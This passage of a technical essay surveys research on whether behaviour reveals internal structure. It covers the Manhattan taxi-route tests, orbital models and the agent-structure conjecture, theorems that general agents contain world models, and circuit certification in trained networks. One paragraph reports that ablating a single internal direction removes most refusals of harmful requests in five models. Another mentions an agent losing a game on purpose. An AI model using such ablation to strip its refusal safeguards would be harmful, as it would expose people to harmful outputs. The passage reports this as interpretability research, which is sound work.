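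It follows that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. If one could, we could find out whether any program computes parity by comparing it with a known parity program. Moore's experimenter was at a disadvantage because he couldn't open the machine, but being able to inspect a program doesn't always reveal how it behaves.

Rabin and Scott give a procedure that always settles whether two finite automata have the same behaviour. They also report that no such procedure exists after a fairly small change to the machines. If an automaton reads two tapes and can move back and forth along them, no algorithm can always decide whether it ever answers "yes".

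We also can't solve the problem by looking for the shortest program, in the hope that it has no redundant parts, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every string. Suppose one could. We could use it in a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But our program would itself be shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. (If the procedure is too long for this, a larger number gives the same contradiction.) Even when we happen to have the shortest program, others of the same length may work differently, and a different programming language may favour a different method.

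Hutter's search for faster programs avoids Rice's theorem by considering only programs proven equivalent to the original. In principle, we could also avoid the theorem by treating every real computer as a finite automaton, since its memory is finite. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to compare one by one. The Myhill-Nerode theorem is more useful when we already know a small automaton that a system should match and can test the system against it.

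### Testing models on the streets of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested transformers in this way. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, one for each street on the route. The automaton for this task has a state for each combination of current intersection and destination, because the legal ways to continue depend only on these two things.

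The researchers trained models on three sets of routes: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and 91 million random routes. Almost every next direction the models predicted was legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time.

A model would match the map if it allowed exactly the legal directions after every possible history, but a model that is nearly always right about the next step can still be far from matching it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. A program that keeps no record of the board and chooses a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because few positions have a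 full column. We may need a continuation hundreds of moves long to tell two positions apart.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations, counting a continuation as allowed if the model gave every step a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, they took two routes to the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. To test distinction, they took two routes leading to different states and looked for continuations that separated them, meaning those allowed after one route but not the other. They compared the separating continuations on the map with those in the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that also separated the routes on the map, and recall is the share of the map's separating continuations that also did so in the model.

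| Training routes | Legal next direction | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Low recall is unsurprising for a model trained only on shortest routes, since this training would tend to push the probability of a legal but roundabout direction below 1 per cent. It doesn't explain the model's poor compression score, though, because the shortest way to continue depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going. The 1 per cent threshold may exaggerate some failures, since a direction with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a difference.

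A test using detours is easier to interpret, and it separated two models that had looked the same on the test of legal next directions. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen direction with the legal one it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When the chance of a replacement at each step was 1 per cent, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent, the share fell to 6 per cent. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 93 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

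Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a street map from the random-route model's directions, but they had to include streets that ran in physically impossible directions and crossed over others. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips in following an accurate map.

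But the models did contain information about where the taxi was. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current intersection from each model's internal activity, and it was right at least 91 per cent of the time for all three. This report defines a world model as information from which the consequences of actions can be predicted, so it matters whether we count information that an outside classifier can use or only information that the model itself uses consistently. The compression test detects inconsistent use, but it can't show that the information is absent.

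### From planetary orbits to the law of gravity

When a learner has seen only a few examples of a hidden rule about strings, its answers for new strings depend on what is built into it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use this to test models that are already trained. They train a model a little further on a few examples of a new task, then look at its answers for the task's other inputs. If the model has learned the states of some world, it should give the same answers for histories that lead to the same state, whatever the new task is, and on at least some tasks it should give different answers for histories that lead to different states.

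One of their models was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it on 100 small sets of examples whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After this training, it often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were very similar.

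They also trained it to predict the force between a planet and the sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² under Newton's law, where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and did not include the distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

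A system can predict orbits without using forces. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The Myhill-Nerode idea also gives a reason to expect part of the transformer's failure. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Histories that differ only in a planet's mass have almost the same continuations, so a machine that predicts positions doesn't need to track the mass. But Newton's formula for the force includes that mass, so even an ideal predictor of positions might have trouble working out the force. Mass can't explain the whole failure, because the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong, and the positions do reveal distance.

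The tests with simpler worlds avoid this problem, because the sequence of moves completely determines the state. In one test, a walker moves left or right along a line of five positions or stays still. All the models' top predictions were legal moves. After further training on new tasks, the models were scored on whether they gave the same answer to move sequences that ended at the same position. A transformer scored 0.48, while an LSTM, an older design that updates a fixed-size state, scored 0.78. The models did equally well on the original task but had learned different things about the line, or at least applied what they had learned to new tasks differently.

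Vafa and colleagues found that, in the board game Othello, models tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. Models trained further to reproduce the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. Grouping boards by their legal next moves is like the first step of the merging procedure, before we check longer continuations. At that step, the counter that outputs "yes" for multiples of four has only two groups, {0} and {1, 2, 3}, though it needs four states to keep counting correctly. Models whose answers followed the board more closely were also better at learning new facts about it, such as which colour had more pieces.

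A more restricted design can make the underlying law easier to recover. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a neural network, trained it on orbital data, and recovered his law of gravitation from it.

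## Does behaving like an agent require being built like one?

Any finite automaton that correctly computes the parity of every string has at least two states, because its behaviour sets a minimum on what it must keep track of. Some researchers in agent foundations hope for a stronger result, that any system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one.

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and John Wentworth posed his own version of the question in 2022. LessWrong's topic page *Agent-Structure Problem* adds that the structure usually involves some kind of search. *Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, calls the implication a "pre-formal conjecture", since nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute.

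Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes agent-like behaviour as changing what would otherwise have happened. The more specific the target a system hits, the more agent-like its behaviour is. Agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that improves as observations come in, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of various actions, and a representation of values that picks out the preferred outcome.

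For example, a delivery robot behaves like an agent if it reaches the right door in many different cities. It has an agent's structure if it builds a map, uses it to compare routes, and takes the one that best suits its purpose. A robot that follows a painted line to the door has no such structure, but it fails if someone paints over the line.

Wentworth's version concerns systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small range of states. He wants to show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process as fairly separate parts. He defines a search process as a part that takes in a goal, outputs a plan, and otherwise interacts little with the rest of the system. Proving that the system merely acts as if it had these parts would not meet his goal.

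The word "robustly" rules out some apparent counterexamples. A short program that exploits one security flaw could take over computers worldwide without planning anything. But it stops working when someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another.

### Is there an agent in the table's past?

A table like Block's seems to be a counterexample to the conjecture. It could store the action an agent would take after each possible sequence of observations, and so behave like the agent without planning.

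Garrabrant doesn't accept the table as a direct counterexample, because producing one may require something agent-like to work out the entries. A simple program could print every possible table, but picking out the right one might also take an agent. He therefore looks for agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, and in the process that brought it to our attention.

This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful. A wasp that repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus benefits from the routine but may not plan it. The agent in the wasp's history is evolution, which Garrabrant wants his notion of agent-like architecture to include. By the same standard, every trained neural network has something agent-like in its past, because training searches for weights that give good results. The conjecture would then be true of every trained network,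 whether or not the network plans. But to predict what a network will do in a new situation, we need to know what is inside it now.

Defining the terms more broadly similarly makes the conjecture easy to prove, because it then implies little about how the system works. If a "world model" is anything that carries information about the world, and "search" is any process that yields information about outcomes, then a system can hardly hit a target reliably without both.

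### What a theorem would have to assume

Altair lists what a precise version would need, starting with a varied class of environments. If the only environments are mazes without loops, a robot can always reach the end by keeping to the left-hand wall, so its success isn't evidence that it uses a map or a plan. We also need a measure of performance across these environments, such as the average value of the outcomes.

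The next requirement limits the length of the system's description, to exclude lookup tables, which grow exponentially with the number of steps they cover. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that efficient encoding can shrink a table, but even the most efficiently encoded table grows with the number of entries. If a much shorter program has the same behaviour, as the switching machine does for parity, it has some structure that the table lacks. The limit must be loose enough to allow at least one real agent.

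Finally, the theorem needs a scale for how agent-like a structure is, with ideal agents at one end and lookup tables at the other. Altair would like a formula that takes a system's description length, running time and performance and gives the least agent structure the system could have. Ideally, this minimum would rise with running time and performance and fall with description length.

The scale is the hardest part, and Altair doesn't define it. Even if someone did, the theorem would not show that behaviour alone implies structure, because a limit on description length is partly a condition on structure, like the size limit that some philosophers added to Turing's test.

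Altair also allows that some systems might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure at all. One reason to take this seriously is that a program might find a good plan without ever storing a best guess about the world. A planner could first work out a model of the world and then use it to choose a plan. Another program could start with a rough plan, repeatedly generate possible models that fit its observations, adjust the plan to do a little better in them, and discard the models. Given unlimited time, it should arrive at the same plan as the first.

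The second program would generally need more computation. The most efficient planners may have to keep modelling and planning separate, in which case finite resources would favour the structure Wentworth describes. So far this is a hope, and the two programs show only that agreement in the limit doesn't require that structure.

### Is having a goal a matter of behaviour?

*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that goal-directedness should be defined by behaviour, because the point of calling a system goal-directed is to single out certain kinds of behaviour, such as those that could lead to a catastrophe. Someone who defines goal-directedness by structure will still choose a structure that leads to such behaviour. On this view, a lookup table is as goal-directed as any other system that behaves the same way.

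This view casts doubt on one of Dovetail's reasons for studying the problem. Dovetail suggests that if the conjecture is false, systems can perform well in many environments without being agents, and that these systems would be less dangerous. But a table that did everything a dangerous planner would do would be just as dangerous. A system without an agent's structure is safer only if it would behave differently somewhere, most likely in situations that nobody has tested.

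Researchers who favour structural definitions reply that two generally intelligent systems could hardly behave identically in every situation without doing basically the same thing internally. They make an exception for an infinite lookup table, but consider it too remote from anything we will encounter to shape our concepts. They also point to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by searching through many possible continuations. One of its neural networks estimates who is winning in a position, and that network plays well even without the search. An observer would find it hard to tell whether the full program or the network alone was playing, but knowing would help predict the moves in new positions.

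The AlphaGo example shows that structure is good evidence about behaviour, but not that goal-directedness is structural. If the network and the full program would choose different moves in some positions, their behaviour differs, since behaviour includes responses to inputs a system never receives. Someone who defines goals by behaviour alone can therefore accept that structure is good evidence. The much stronger claim that equally intelligent systems must work alike amounts to a version of the conjecture that Garrabrant and Wentworth want to prove.

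But it is hard to say which behaviour amounts to having a goal. Tugby (2024) examines the "cybernetic" theory of goals, which has behaviourist roots. The theory seems to need claims about what a system would do in other circumstances, and Tugby finds it difficult to state these without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. For example, if a system has a goal whenever it would reach the same state from many starting points, then a marble in a bowl has the goal of resting at the bottom. Adding that the system must reach the state because it is aiming to would make the definition circular.

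*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the further problem of how to tell whether a system has a goal or merely could achieve it. A chess program that always loses might be trying to win and playing badly, or it might be losing on purpose. The paper questions the assumptions behind both structural and behavioural approaches. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more hopeful, and proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of one.

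### Finding probabilities in an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. The theorem does not need a definition of agent structure.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current state. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on their error.

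The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually, and they can also require a certain action. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also include alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes many steps in the right order, or find an engineer and report the fault.

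The agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each goal and history so far. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to find this number from a robot's choices. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can try the button ten times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times. Each alternative starts with a different action, so we can tell from the robot's first action which one it has chosen.

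If k is 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so a perfect robot chooses "more than". If k is 7, the door will open at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the robot chooses "at most". It switches at seven out of ten, so we can estimate the probability that the door opens as 0.7 without trying the button or looking inside the robot.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 gives a rougher estimate. It may choose either alternative when k is 6 or 7, because the less likely one still has more than half the probability of the other. When k is 5, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, so it has to choose "more than", and when k is 8 it has to choose "at most". The switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

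Richens and colleagues prove that, for any probability P in the environment, the error of the estimate is no more than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Ten attempts give a depth of 21, because each attempt has two sub-goals (one for reaching and pressing the button, one for the result) and the first action adds one more. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51, or 25 attempts, and at most 0.05 at depth 201, or 100 attempts. The actual error can be much smaller. With 25 attempts, a perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13, so the estimate would be off by only 0.02.

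Even a poor agent gives a good estimate if it can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but at depth 501 the error is still at most 0.1. Rare events are harder to detect. If the door opens only 1 per cent of the time, it will probably stay shut for all 25 attempts, so a perfect agent makes the same choices as it would if the door could never open.

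The theorem applies only to agents that are reasonably good at every goal it covers, though the proof uses only a small set of those goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet this condition, using a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the estimates still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method may therefore work for agents that are good only on average, at least in small environments.

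### Why short-sighted agents reveal so little

The error limit is uninformative for agents that can handle only one-step goals. If one button opens the door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, an agent whose goal is to open the door in one step presses the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that this problem can't be avoided. Even if we know what a perfect short-sighted agent would choose for every immediate goal, we can't narrow down any of the probabilities of its actions' effects. Its choices show which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but the same choices would also be perfect if every action had the same effects. Longer goals reveal more because they make the agent compare different numbers of successes for the same action, and that comparison depends on the action's probability of success.

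A system can behave perfectly in one respect while needing almost no knowledge of its environment. Models trained on Manhattan taxi routes had a similar weakness. Nearly every next direction they gave was legal, but their answers didn't fit any consistent map.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the state of the environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

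If an agent chooses at random, we can look at which alternative it chooses more often. This works only if δ is less than 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives has at least half the best possible chance of success, so it can meet a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything about the probability. Below 0.5, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough. The new limit on the error is higher, as these values for P = 0.5 show:

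| Depth | Attempts | No randomness, δ = 0 | No randomness, δ = 0.4 | Randomness allowed, δ = 0 | Randomness allowed, δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for agents that don't choose at random. With 25 attempts, the original either-or goal covers all 33,554,432 possible sequences of successes and failures. Each new goal has only two sequences, such as "the door opens seven times in a row" and "the door stays shut once". If the door opens with probability 0.8, these have probabilities of 0.21 and 0.20, so a perfect agent chooses the first. The next goal requires eight openings instead of seven, which has a probability of only 0.17, so the agent switches to the second. From these two choices alone, we can calculate that the door's probability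 of opening is between 0.797 and 0.812.

The result about hidden states is stranger because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the button and press it as many times as the goal requires, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent's only real decision is its first action, when it chooses between "at most" and "more than", which requires knowing the probability.

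This works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes leaves open how much we could recover in that case, and adds that the result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. These are serious gaps for real systems, which have to act on what they can observe and usually have limited time.

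### What it means to contain a model

The method uses only the agent's policy, so it recovers the same model from any two agents with the same policy, even if one of them is a lookup table.

An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 25 attempts, each combination needs 25 either-or questions, one for each k from 0 to 24, so the method needs 50,000 first actions. At one bit each, a table could store these in about six kilobytes. Its answers for the door would be a row of "more than" followed by a row of "at most", and the probability could be estimated from where they change. The table would need many more entries to achieve the goals, but the method doesn't use those entries to estimate the probabilities.

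The table contains a world model if a world model is just information from which we can predict the consequences of actions. But nothing in the table uses that information to make a prediction. The table retrieves its choice for k = 6 separately from its choice for k = 7, and changing one does not change the other.

If "contains a world model" means what the theorem proves, it is a behavioural definition, because any two systems with the same policy either both meet it or both fail it. The theorem therefore connects one fact about behaviour with another. Richens and colleagues accept much of this when they say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The proof wouldn't meet Wentworth's standard, because he requires separate internal parts and an environment with hidden states. Cifuentes addresses only the hidden states.

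The theorem still shows more than some older results. Economists and philosophers have long known that an agent whose choices follow certain rules of rationality acts as if it had beliefs and preferences. But as Richens and colleagues point out, we may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random, which needn't have learned anything. Their method recovers the environment's true probabilities, so a successful agent must have got that information from somewhere.

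They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations because the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that a designer can't avoid learning how the environment behaves, but not that what is learned must be represented explicitly, which is the claim Brooks rejected.

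It does have one consequence for structure, which resembles the minimum number of states in an automaton. If the error is at most 0.05, no single policy is good enough for two environments whose door probabilities differ by more than 0.1. Ten values, from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.11, therefore need ten different policies. An agent that could be built for any of the ten must contain at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the door. A hundred independent probabilities require about 330 bits, wherever and however the agent stores them.

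This minimum applies only to agents that know the environment before they start. The robot has to choose between "at most" and "more than" before trying the button. A newcomer that could learn the odds after a few tries would fail, though it might do better than the robot in an unfamiliar building. Richens and colleagues recognise that agents will need to learn as they go in environments they can't model beforehand. Their "general" agents can pursue many goals in one familiar environment, which is narrower than what people usually mean by general intelligence.

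We can rule out a complete table for all these goals only if we add a limit on size. With 20 states and five actions, there are more than 2^10,200 goals of depth 51 that offer just two alternatives. Each can be written down in a few kilobytes, but no machine could store a separate choice for every one. A machine that handled them all would have to work out its choices, though it might do so like the program that discards its models.

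## Do trained networks that behave alike work alike inside?

A theorem can establish the least that a system must keep track of to behave as it does, but it can't establish which of the structures that meet this requirement will result from training. Researchers investigate this by changing internal parts of trained networks and observing how the outputs change.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ran such experiments on networks ranging from six hidden units to 7.6 billion parameters, and worked out what this method can establish. Their clearest example is a pair of tiny networks they designed by hand.

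### A loop and a chain with the same outputs

The first network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed signals back to one another. It has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit reads the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on, so every unit computes a parity. Each unit gets its parity right with a probability between 0.78 and 0.85.

The input is unit 1's starting state, and the output is its state two steps later. If no unit computes incorrectly, the output equals the input. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each hold a parity that includes the input. Unit 1 then takes the parity of those three values, which counts its own starting state three times and every other unit's starting state twice. The states counted twice cancel out, leaving the input. With unreliable units, the output is still right if an even number of the four computations go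 wrong, which happens with probability 0.578.

The second network is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel only one way. Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and unit 4 copies unit 3, each with reliability 0.697. After two steps, unit 3 matches unit 1's starting state if both copies were right or both were wrong, which also has probability 0.578. If unit 3 is the output, the chain and the recurrent network have the same input-output law from all 16 starting states.

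The two networks differ in integrated information, written φ. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own previous and next states is lost when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. In the chain, nothing feeds into unit 1, so we can cut it off from incoming signals without losing anything, and φ is zero. In the recurrent network, every cut loses some of that power, and φ is 0.28 bits. Integrated information theory identifies φ with consciousness, and scientists dispute whether the theory is scientific, but this example uses φ only as a quantity that depends on structure.

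The two networks match only when their outputs are read two steps after the input. After one step, unit 1 of the recurrent network holds the parity of the other three starting states and no information about the input, while unit 2 of the chain already holds a copy of the input. An observer who could also read the outputs after one step would soon tell the networks apart.

He and colleagues also prove that a feed-forward network can match any recurrent network of this general type after any chosen number of steps, T. To build the feed-forward network, we make T + 1 copies of the recurrent network's units. Each copy after the first takes its input from the one before it, using the original rules. After T steps, the last copy has the same probability of being in any given state as the original network. But the feed-forward network's φ is zero, because nothing feeds into the first copy.

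This twin is harder to dismiss than Block's table. A network of four units running for 100 steps needs a twin with 404 units, and doubling the number of steps only roughly doubles the twin's size. A size limit that rules out every large table would therefore still allow many of these twins. As with tables, though, no single twin works for every number of steps.

In their 2019 "unfolding argument", Doerig and colleagues used this kind of construction to argue that theories tying consciousness to causal structure can't explain it. By contrast, He and colleagues conclude only that behaviour alone can't decide between two implementations, but a recording from inside can. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and unit 4 starts off. After one step, unit 2 will probably be on in the chain, where it copies unit 1, and off in the recurrent network, where it takes the parity of units 1, 3 and 4. With varied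 starting states and a sensor that errs 10 per cent of the time, about 17 recordings of unit 2 are enough on average to favour the true network by 20 to 1.

### What an experiment can certify

Suppose we want to establish that φ is above zero, with at most a 5 per cent chance of claiming this when it is false. He and colleagues consider all the mechanisms for which the claim would be false and look for the one whose results would be hardest to distinguish from the actual network's. The information distance, D*, is the average evidence per trial against that mechanism with the best mix of available experiments.

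If a trial succeeds with probability p in the actual network and q in the rival, the evidence per trial is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The information distance is zero when p and q are equal. The claim about φ is false for the chain, yet the chain predicts exactly the same results as the recurrent network for every test that sets the input and reads the output two steps later, so the distance is zero for these tests. In that case, He and colleagues prove, any procedure with a 5 per cent error limit will assert the claim at most 5 per cent of the time, even though it is true, and more trials won't help.

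If D* is above zero, a procedure that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D* trials,

where α is the permitted chance of error. For example, suppose we claim that an intervention on a network works more than 90 per cent of the time. If it really works 96.3 per cent of the time, the closest rival is a network in which it works exactly 90 per cent of the time. D* is then about 0.028, and we need at least 106 trials. If it really works 90.7 per cent of the time, D* is about 0.00028, and we need roughly 11,000. So coming nine times closer to the threshold makes the claim about a hundred times more expensive to establish.

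Some structural quantities also jump when a network changes slightly. To calculate φ, we choose the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, then report the total damage. When all four units of the recurrent network have a reliability of about 0.822, φ is 1.13 bits. If one unit becomes even slightly less reliable, a different cut does the least damage per connection, and φ drops to 0.33 bits. Near such a jump, it can take an enormous number of trials to establish that φ is above 0.5, even when it is far above, because φ is below 0.5 in an almost identical network.

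Even recording three of the four units isn't always enough to determine φ, because networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits can then give identical one-step results.

### Thirty parity networks and six GPT-2 models

He and his colleagues then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report the running parity of strings of six digits. All 30 learned the task perfectly.

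To find out which units carry the parity, the researchers transferred values from one run to another. For example, suppose a network reads 011, which has even parity, in one run and 001, which has odd parity, in another. The researchers replace the values of some units in the first run with those from the second, then let the network read 100. If the chosen units carry the parity, the network will continue as if it had started with 001, and answer "even" instead of "odd".

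They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four. During training, one network's circuit shrank from four units to three while its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

These results show that accuracy doesn't determine how many units carry the parity. The networks could still use the same algorithm, with one spreading the distinction between "odd so far" and "even so far" over more units than another. They may also behave differently. They give the same answers for strings of six digits, but their confidence in those answers could differ, and so could their answers for longer strings.

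The researchers ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and on five models with the same architecture that other researchers had trained from different random starting points (seeds). The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Here the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Each model has 144 heads, and the researchers tested every pair of them and every combination of the 14 most influential.

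| Model | Accuracy | Success rate of best pair | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Layers of the smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

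The five models that differ only in their seeds are very alike, although He and colleagues emphasise the differences. Each needs two heads at the 90 per cent threshold, one in layer 8 and the other one or two layers later. It doesn't matter which head within a layer each model uses, because swapping two heads in the same layer along with their weights leaves the outputs unchanged, like the swaps of units in Sussmann's theorem. The five models differ in circuit size only at the higher threshold. OpenAI's model needs more heads at both thresholds, but its training differed in more than the seed.

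The number of interventions needed to certify these circuits was in line with the theory. The researchers typically needed 528 to establish that two heads are enough for seed 21, and 43,756 for seed 49, whose best pair is nine times closer to the threshold. The usual practice of estimating success on a fixed batch of prompts is less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method led to accepting it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

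### Audits of larger models

For larger models, nobody can calculate all the right answers in advance. He and colleagues audited seven chat models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families. The tasks were completing sentences with the right name, recalling countries' capitals and answering multiple-choice questions.

For each model and task, the researchers searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot study. Before running the real test, they wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within their predicted 80 per cent range for 89 per cent of the certified claims.

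Three of the Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two attention heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed exactly three. One successful set is enough to show that three heads suffice, but proving that no two heads would do required ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model.

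He and colleagues also tested how models refuse harmful requests. In five models, they removed a single direction, meaning one particular combination of values, from the internal activity. The models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4 per cent after it. The researchers counted any reply with a typical refusal phrase near its start as a refusal. Adding such a direction made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. The researchers needed only 120 to 200 interventions per model to establish that removal stops most refusals.

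These certificates show which parts can change the answer, but not how those parts work. Two heads in one model might use the same method as three in another.

### Different weights, identical outputs

Trained networks with equal accuracy rarely have exactly the same outputs. To hold the outputs fixed while the inside changes, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to solve with algebra. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights, W₁, to get the values of its hidden layer, and multiplies those by another, W₂, to get its output:

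y = W₂W₁x.

A two-layer linear network computes y = W₂W₁x. If the weights are single numbers, 2 and 2 give y = 4x, and so do 8 and 0.5. In a larger network, where the weights are matrices, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q. The outputs stay the same because the two changes cancel, but the weights and hidden values can change gradually and almost without limit. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, researchers found weights for which the items' hidden values, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

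This is a problem for the common method of comparing networks with each other or with brains by checking which inputs have similar hidden values. In the elephant network, these similarities reflect an arbitrary choice of weights rather than the hierarchy. The training data completely determine the similarities only in special solutions, such as those with the smallest weights.

The solutions also differ in how well they withstand noise in their weights. If x is 1 and we add small random errors to both weights, the average squared error in the output is nearly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 for the network with weights 2 and 2, and 64.25 for the one with weights 8 and 0.5. Noise in the input affects both networks equally, because both multiply it by 4.

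Braun and colleagues show that networks robust to noise in their weights must have hidden-layer similarities that reflect the task. Robustness to noise in the input and good performance on new data do not require them. Their simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results.

Requiring a network to keep working when its weights change slightly limits the structures it can have, much as limiting the number of comparisons limits which sorting methods can be used. Real computers impose a mild version of this requirement because they round every weight to a finite number of digits.

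### The clock and the pizza

Linear networks all just multiply matrices, so the differences between them may seem superficial. Small transformers trained on modular addition appeared to be a better example of networks using different algorithms for the same task. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

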